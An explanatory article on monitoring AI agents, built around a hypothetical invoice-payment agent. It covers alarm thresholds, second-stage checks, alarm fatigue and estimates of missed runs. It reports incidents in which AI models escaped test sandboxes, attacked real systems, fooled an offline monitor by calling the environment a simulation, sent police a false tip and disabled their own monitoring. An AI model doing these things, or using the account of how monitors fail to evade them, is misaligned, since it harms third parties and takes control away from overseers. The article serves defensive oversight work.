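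*M*ₜ = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π)

This estimates how many times more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. If 90% of past runs succeeded and *g* has fallen to 60%, the evidence is (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6.

*M*ₜ corresponds to the gambler's wealth in the betting method for drift. If the estimates were exact, a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5% of good runs, by Ville's inequality. Because the estimates have errors, Sadhuka and colleagues use the second group of runs to set the threshold. They take the highest *M*ₜ in each successful run and apply the rule for trusted runs to these maximums. A good run can cause a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, not to each step separately.

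They tested the method on agents that answered questions or solved mathematics problems. These are the results for one set of questions, HotpotQA, with a limit of 40% on false alarms:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with an alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| *M*ₜ, with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, with a threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
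| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the false alarm limit. E-valuator detected more than twice as many failures as the other, though partly because its false alarm rate was closer to the limit.

On one set of mathematics problems, ending flagged runs early saved only 16% of the tokens and lost 14% of the correct answers. The other methods saved less than 2% of the tokens at similar accuracy. For the invoice agent, the main benefit of an early alarm is that it can come before the payment.

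A 40% limit on the false-alarm rate can make sense where failures are common and a false alarm leads only to a second attempt. The agent failed 43% of the time on those mathematics problems. For the invoice agent, even a 5% limit would allow about 500 false alarms a day, because E-valuator controls the false-alarm rate but does not adjust for how rare failures are. It also needs enough labelled failures to estimate *g*. A company with very few labelled failures could still set a threshold using the verifier's lowest score in each trusted run.

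### A fixed number of reviews

The company could instead decide how many runs its staff can check, say 50 a day, and review those with the highest scores. This makes the workload predictable, but with ten bad runs a day, precision can be at most 20%.

A limit on how many alarms staff can review can change which monitor is better. The GPT-4.1-mini judge detects more bad runs than the o4-mini judge, but a much smaller share of its alarms are bad runs. If staff reviewed a random 50 of its 569 alarms each day, they would find fewer than one bad run a day on average. If they reviewed 50 of the o4-mini judge's 100 or so alarms instead, they would find about four.

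A fixed budget works badly on unusual days. An attacker could send dozens of strange but harmless invoices to push a fraudulent one out of the top 50. The company should review any run with an extremely high score, even if this exceeds the budget, and investigate if far more runs than usual score highly. The company also can't know the day's top 50 until the day ends, so it would have to wait until evening to send the day's payments, holding back those 50 for review.

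The right budget depends on what a review costs and what it can save. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs €5, and a bad run costs the company €2,000 on average. Reviewing all 569 alarms would take 12 people and cost about €2,850 a day, but it could prevent losses of about €19,000. A review is then worthwhile if the chance that the run is bad exceeds 0.25%, so a precision of 1.7% would be good enough. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad run they see.

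The company doesn't always have to investigate at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies". Waiting does little harm when an invoice isn't due for two weeks, so the company could hold the payment and see whether the supplier's next invoice also raises an alarm.

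### A second check

Another option is to pass every alarm to a second monitor. Suppose it detects 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Of the 569 daily alarms, about 37 would remain, nine for bad runs and 28 for good ones, which is a precision of 24%. The second monitor would miss about one more bad run every two days, and the 569 extra checks would add delay and computation.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently. The first monitor, a language model, has already flagged the 559 good runs that reach the second. A second model trained on similar text and given the same trace and a similar prompt may flag them for the same reasons, such as an urgent tone in a supplier's email. If it flagged half of these good runs, 289 alarms would remain, and the precision would be only 3%.

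Anthropic's check on Claude Code shows that similar stages can still work well together. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, but the first gives an immediate yes or no and leans towards blocking, while the second reasons before it decides. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two together blocked 0.4%, so the second stage dismissed about 95% of the first's false alarms, as in the invoice calculation. It also dismissed some correct alarms, which raised misses from 6.6% to 17% in the small set of real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

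These results don't show that the stages err independently. Anthropic deliberately made the first stage overcautious, so many of its false alarms may have been easy to dismiss. The second stage might have performed about as well alone. If so, the first stage mainly reduces how many actions the second has to reason about.

A second stage can't remove false alarms that never reach it. Felicia and colleagues tested a combination that used the fixed text patterns for clear cases and sent only doubtful steps to the judge. This combination flagged 44.4% of good runs, compared with 5.6% for the judge alone, because the patterns often gave wrong results with high confidence.

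For the invoice agent, the best second check would use different evidence from the first. If a judge model flags an email as suspicious, a program can compare the account number with the supplier file, and an employee can phone the supplier. The email's tone does not affect either result.

### Deviations that are real but harmless

Some alarms correctly identify a deviation that does no harm. A company's yearly insurance premium, for example, is an unusual payment and may score higher than a fraudulent one. Raising the threshold would then remove the alarm for the fraud before the alarm for the premium, so the company has to change what the monitor looks for instead.

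Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much this can help. In their tests, an agent read a record and planned an action, but the record or something related to it could change before the agent acted. For example, the agent might be about to publish a set of data that had passed validation. A new audit entry would change the record's version number without affecting the data, whereas a failed validation would make publishing unsafe. The researchers compared three checks on 1,600 harmless changes:

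| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% |
| The conditions for a safe action no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three checks allowed an unsafe action in the main tests, but the third missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover.

The same trade-off applies to the invoice agent's monitor. An alarm on every edit to the supplier file between approval and payment would often be set off by a corrected address. Limiting the alarm to account number changes would make it go off much less often, but it would miss a fraudster who first changed the supplier's phone number so that the company's confirmation call went to the wrong person.

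Exceptions for known harmless cases should be narrow for the same reason. The company could exempt one payment a year to its insurer's usual account, provided it is no more than 10% above the previous year's. Exempting all insurance payments would let a thief avoid the alarm by labelling a payment as insurance.

### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms may stop examining them. Studies cited by Axelsson suggest that most operators in places such as power stations and paper mills lose faith in a warning system well before half of its alarms are false. When Axelsson's paper appeared, nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Security experts had long known that intruders could take advantage of a similar effect by breaking in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

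Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

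Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and they were busy with another task, unlike staff whose job is to review alarms. Still, the decline within a session is what alarm fatigue would produce.

If the company's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the bad runs among their 569 alarms, they would prevent losses of about €2,600 a day. The reviews would cost about €2,850, so they would no longer be worthwhile. A monitor with fewer alarms could then be better even if it detected fewer bad runs.

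How a question is presented may also affect how carefully people review it. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans may need more changes, but people may also look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. The company could combine all alarms about one supplier into a single case and show the reviewer the evidence, such as an account number from an email next to the one in the supplier file.

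### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI has reported a far lower alert rate for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the company said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of their runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which staff reviewed. Many came from deliberate tests by OpenAI employees. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

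That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. If the invoice agent's monitor raised alerts at that rate, the company would have at most one alert a day to review, but the monitor would miss at least nine of the ten bad runs.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes its monitoring in more detail, listing probes of the model's activations, a model that reviews runs, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Activations and text are different kinds of evidence, so these layers may share fewer errors than two similar judges would.

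We can't tell from the March figures how many bad runs the monitor missed. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved, or that the monitor often missed it when they did. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but the cases employees notice are probably the easiest to detect. Suppose 1,000 runs had gone wrong, employees had reported 20 of them, and the monitor had flagged those 20 and 200 others. OpenAI's statement would still be true, even though the monitor had missed 780 bad runs.

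## Estimating what the monitor misses and how late it is

A missed run raises no alarm, so the company can't count its monitor's misses as it counts false alarms. It has to estimate them, including bad runs that never reached the monitor. Harm can get past a monitoring system through four gaps:

| Gap | Example for the invoice agent | How the company could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitors the agent | A test copy of the agent still has working bank credentials | Compare the model provider's bill with the runs the monitor received |
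| Nobody records the event | The log doesn't show where an account number came from | Compare the log with the bank statement and other outside records |
| No rule or past run covers the behaviour | The agent starts promising suppliers early payment in exchange for discounts | Read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm |
| The alarm comes after the harm | The monitor flags a payment the morning after the bank sent it | Measure the time from the action to the alarm and from the alarm to the response |

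To see how misses and delays add up, suppose 100 of a company's agent runs go wrong. Ten involve an agent that nobody connected to the monitor, and nine of the other 90 lack an event the monitor needs, which leaves 81. The monitor's rules and baselines flag 60 of these, but 15 of the alarms come after the money has gone. The company has detected 60% of the bad runs and prevented the harm in 45%. A test that used only complete traces from monitored agents would have given a detection rate of 74% (60 of 81).

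### How late the alarm comes

Felicia and colleagues designed StepShield to measure when an alarm comes as well as whether it comes. It contains 9,429 synthetic runs by coding agents, based on 127 patterns of real incidents. In each bad run, a label marks the step *r* where the agent first does something it shouldn't. If *a* is the step of the monitor's first alarm, then

early intervention rate = (bad runs where *r* ≤ *a* ≤ *r* + *k*) / (bad runs with any alarm)

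The researchers set *k* to 3 to give a person or an automatic switch a few steps to stop the agent. If the agent goes wrong at step 6, an alarm at steps 6 to 9 counts as early. An alarm at step 12 is late, and one at step 2 doesn't count as early because the agent hadn't done anything wrong yet.

The rate leaves out bad runs that the monitor missed completely, so a monitor that caught one bad run in a hundred, on time, would score a perfect 1. Multiplying the rate by the detection rate corrects this and gives the share of all bad runs that the monitor caught in time:

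| Monitor | Bad runs detected | Early intervention rate | All bad runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Text patterns, with the judge for doubtful steps | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 types of constraint | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% |

The 847 patterns detected 86% of the bad runs, but they timed their alarms no better than chance. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24. The patterns matched ordinary code, so their first alarm came, on average, five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The judge's typical alarm came at the step where the agent first did something wrong.

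Two monitors can have the same accuracy and very different timing, so Felicia and colleagues are right in principle that accuracy and similar measures can't reveal this gap. In this test, though, those measures did separate the two monitors clearly. The judge had an accuracy of 95% and the patterns 54%, because the patterns match ordinary code, which causes false alarms on good runs as well as premature alarms on bad ones. The early intervention rate is more useful for comparing monitors that both have few false alarms.

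The researchers also conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to live oversight, but their evidence covers only text patterns and broad constraints applied to code. A rule that forbids payment without approval differs because it triggers at the forbidden payment.

Timing also varied with the type of misbehaviour. The judge's early intervention rate was 1.00 for destructive actions, hijacked computing resources and attacks through software dependencies. It was 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents giving themselves extra permissions, which can look like a routine change. Each category had only about 18 bad runs, so these differences are uncertain.

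#### The limits of generated runs

GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs, and the researchers acknowledge that the text is cleaner than real logs. A judge model may find a violation easier to spot when another language model was asked to write it. The main results also come from only 216 of the 9,429 runs.

A more basic problem is that every bad run in StepShield has a clear first wrong step, while many real failures don't. If the invoice agent refers slightly fewer invoices to people each week, no single step marks the start of the failure, so the early intervention rate is undefined. The 0.89 figure therefore probably overstates how promptly a judge would catch problems in real use.

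#### Measuring lateness for payments

A window of three steps is too long for the invoice agent, because a wrong payment takes only one step. If the payment takes effect immediately, the company should set *k* to 0 and have the gateway wait for the monitor's verdict before sending the money.

If the bank sends payments in batches, hours matter more than steps. Suppose the agent orders a payment at 10:00, the monitor raises an alarm at 11:00, and the bank releases the day's batch at 16:00. A reviewer who gets to the alarm after three hours still has two hours to stop the payment, but one who gets to it the next morning is too late. The company should therefore measure the delay until somebody acts, not just until the alarm is raised.

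### Planting test deviations

The most direct way to estimate misses is to create bad runs on purpose. The company could submit 50 fake invoices with false account numbers and block the resulting payments just before they go out. If the monitor flags 45, its detection rate for this kind of fraud is about 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%.

What a test covers depends on where it starts. Feeding a finished trace to the monitor tests only its rules or its judge. Sending a fake invoice through the real mailbox also tests whether the framework records the right events, whether the alarm reaches a person and whether that person recognises the problem. The person may fail to recognise it even when the monitor works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false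 positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Planted tests give a detection rate only for the kinds of deviation that somebody thought to plant. If the monitor catches 90% of false account numbers in the test but misses every other kind of deviation, and false account numbers make up 60% of the company's bad runs, its overall detection rate is 54%. The company can't calculate that overall rate without knowing the mix of bad runs, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

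Testing the monitor on emergent failures is also difficult because the agent may not misbehave on request. The company can script the bad actions instead, but a scripted run lacks the reasoning a misbehaving agent would have produced, and a judge that reads reasoning may respond differently without it. Recordings of real incidents avoid this problem, so the company should keep them all and replay them whenever it changes the monitor.

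### Comparing two monitors

A second estimate uses the overlap between two monitors. Suppose that over a few days monitor A finds 40 bad runs and monitor B finds 30, after people have removed the false alarms, and 20 runs are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, or half. If B finds half of all bad runs, and it found 30, there must be about 60 in total:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

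The monitors found 50 different bad runs between them, so they missed about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. With numbers this small, chance alone makes any total from about 50 to 70 plausible.

The calculation assumes that the monitors miss bad runs independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, there are more than 60 bad runs. For example, there might be another 30 fraudulent invoices with perfect paperwork, which neither monitor can detect. The monitors' lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 90. Two judge models that read the same trace are likely to miss the same bad runs.

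The formula will also give far too high a total if A specialises in suspicious emails and B in duplicate payments, because they will rarely find the same run. The company should use two monitors that can each detect most kinds of bad runs but rely on different evidence, such as a judge that reads the emails and a check against suppliers' account statements.

Reports from employees or customers can serve as the second list, but they tend to include the most obvious cases. If the monitor has flagged every reported case, as OpenAI said of its own monitor in March 2026, the formula estimates zero misses, no matter how many bad runs went unreported.

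A thorough check of randomly chosen runs would have fewer blind spots than any monitor, but it requires checking many runs when bad ones are rare. Of 1,000 randomly chosen invoice runs, only about one would be bad, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

### When there are no alarms

Suppose the monitor raises no alarms in 10,000 runs. The company can still calculate the highest rate of bad runs that fits this result. If a share *p* of runs are bad and the monitor detects a share *d* of those, the chance of no alarm in *n* runs is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

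*p* ≈ 3/(*nd*)

With a perfect monitor, *d* is 1, and the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 runs in 10,000 are bad. That limit rises to about 6 in 10,000 if the monitor detects half of bad runs, and to about 30 in 10,000 if it detects a tenth. If the company doesn't know whether the monitor can detect a certain kind of failure at all, the lack of alarms puts no limit on how common that failure is.

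The value of *d* usually has to come from planted tests, so the limit applies only to the kinds of failure that the company tested. The limit also assumes that bad runs occur independently at a steady rate, which isn't the case when an attacker waits for the holidays.

For the invoice agent, a day without alarms should cause concern. About ten runs a day are bad, and a monitor that detects half of them would miss all ten only about once in a thousand days (0.5¹⁰). More likely, the monitor has stopped working or never received the runs.

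### Anthropic's search for missed incidents

Several incidents in 2026 illustrate these gaps and estimates. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used a password or key leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's and deleted a user account. The runs lasted about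 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

The main gap was that monitoring did not properly cover these agents. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it writes that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling limits detection, because a company that reviews 5% of its transcripts will miss 95% of one-off incidents even if its reviewer is perfect.

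The search for past incidents had a similar gap. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, but the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access, so the scan couldn't detect any incidents in that set. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

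Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training, subagents and other internal sources, not from customers' ordinary use. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

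Finding the known incidents again serves as a very small planted test. A scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). At that detection rate, the scan could plausibly find nothing new even if there were up to about six further incidents. The four incidents also resembled one another, since all came from tests built by the same partner. The result is fairly good evidence that there were few other incidents of this kind, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no sign of internet access.

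### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, including Claude Code's automated check and an offline monitor. In the offline monitor, a judge model reads transcripts afterwards and a second stage filters its alarms. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it recognised that the system was real.

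| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code check | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions, so probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the incident, but only after the model describes the harm |
| Classifiers for hacking | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% | Flag over 40% |

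The classifiers for hacking would have stopped all three runs, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests, where hacking is the assigned task, because they flag too much. The instructions alone triggered them, before the models had done anything.

The offline monitor failed on the most serious incident because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. The monitor treated this description as true and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

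Removing the reasoning would not always help. In the research model's run, the offline monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and described it. A company could run one judge with the agent's reasoning and another without it, and investigate alarms from either. This would cost more and raise more false alarms, but the two judges would be less likely to miss the same run than two that both read the reasoning.

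A detection rate per action can be hard to interpret, as the percentages for the Claude Code check also show. Blocking one action doesn't stop the run, and Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block. The check prompts the user to step in after three blocks in a row. If blocks occurred independently, the chance that any given three successive actions were all blocked would be about 29% at a block rate of 66%, but only about 0.03% at a rate of 7%. The user would therefore probably have learned of the Mythos 5 attack quickly, but might never have learned of the research model's.

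Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which block attempts to escape a test environment, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitors in response to the incidents, so this tests them on a known kind of failure, and future incidents may be different.

### A false police tip found after 72 days

A less severe case came to light in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

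No rule covered what the agent did in this case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for these banned actions could have classified the run as compliant. A monitor that flagged anything outside a list of permitted actions would have caught it, provided the list left out submitting forms.

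The alarm was also very late. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude had submitted it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nine days later, on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter limited the harm, but it also meant that nobody at the police department could complain, so a company that relies on complaints to learn what its monitor missed would not have heard about this tip.

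A 72-day delay would be much more costly for the invoice agent. At ten bad runs a day, 720 would go through before anyone noticed, and the bank probably could not recover most of the money.

We can't estimate from this case how often such incidents happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and then for milder ones. It is still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, so any count of known cases is only a lower limit until the search is complete.

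### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

All three estimates assume that the monitor still works as it did when the company tested it, but an agent can interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring that covered them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The agent should therefore have no permission to change the monitor's code or settings, the logs the monitor reads, or the channel that carries its alarms. Telling the agent to leave the monitor alone isn't enough, because an agent may misread an instruction or put its task first.

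This is fairly easy for the invoice agent, which needs access to invoices and a payment tool but not to the servers that run the gateway and the monitor. It is harder for a coding agent whose job includes maintaining the software that contains the monitor. In that case, the company should run the monitor on a separate system and require a person to approve any change that affects the monitor.

The company also needs a way to notice if the monitor stops. Every hour, a program that the agent can't control could send a fake invoice with a known false account number. If no alarm arrives within ten minutes, the gateway would hold all payments until someone finds out why.
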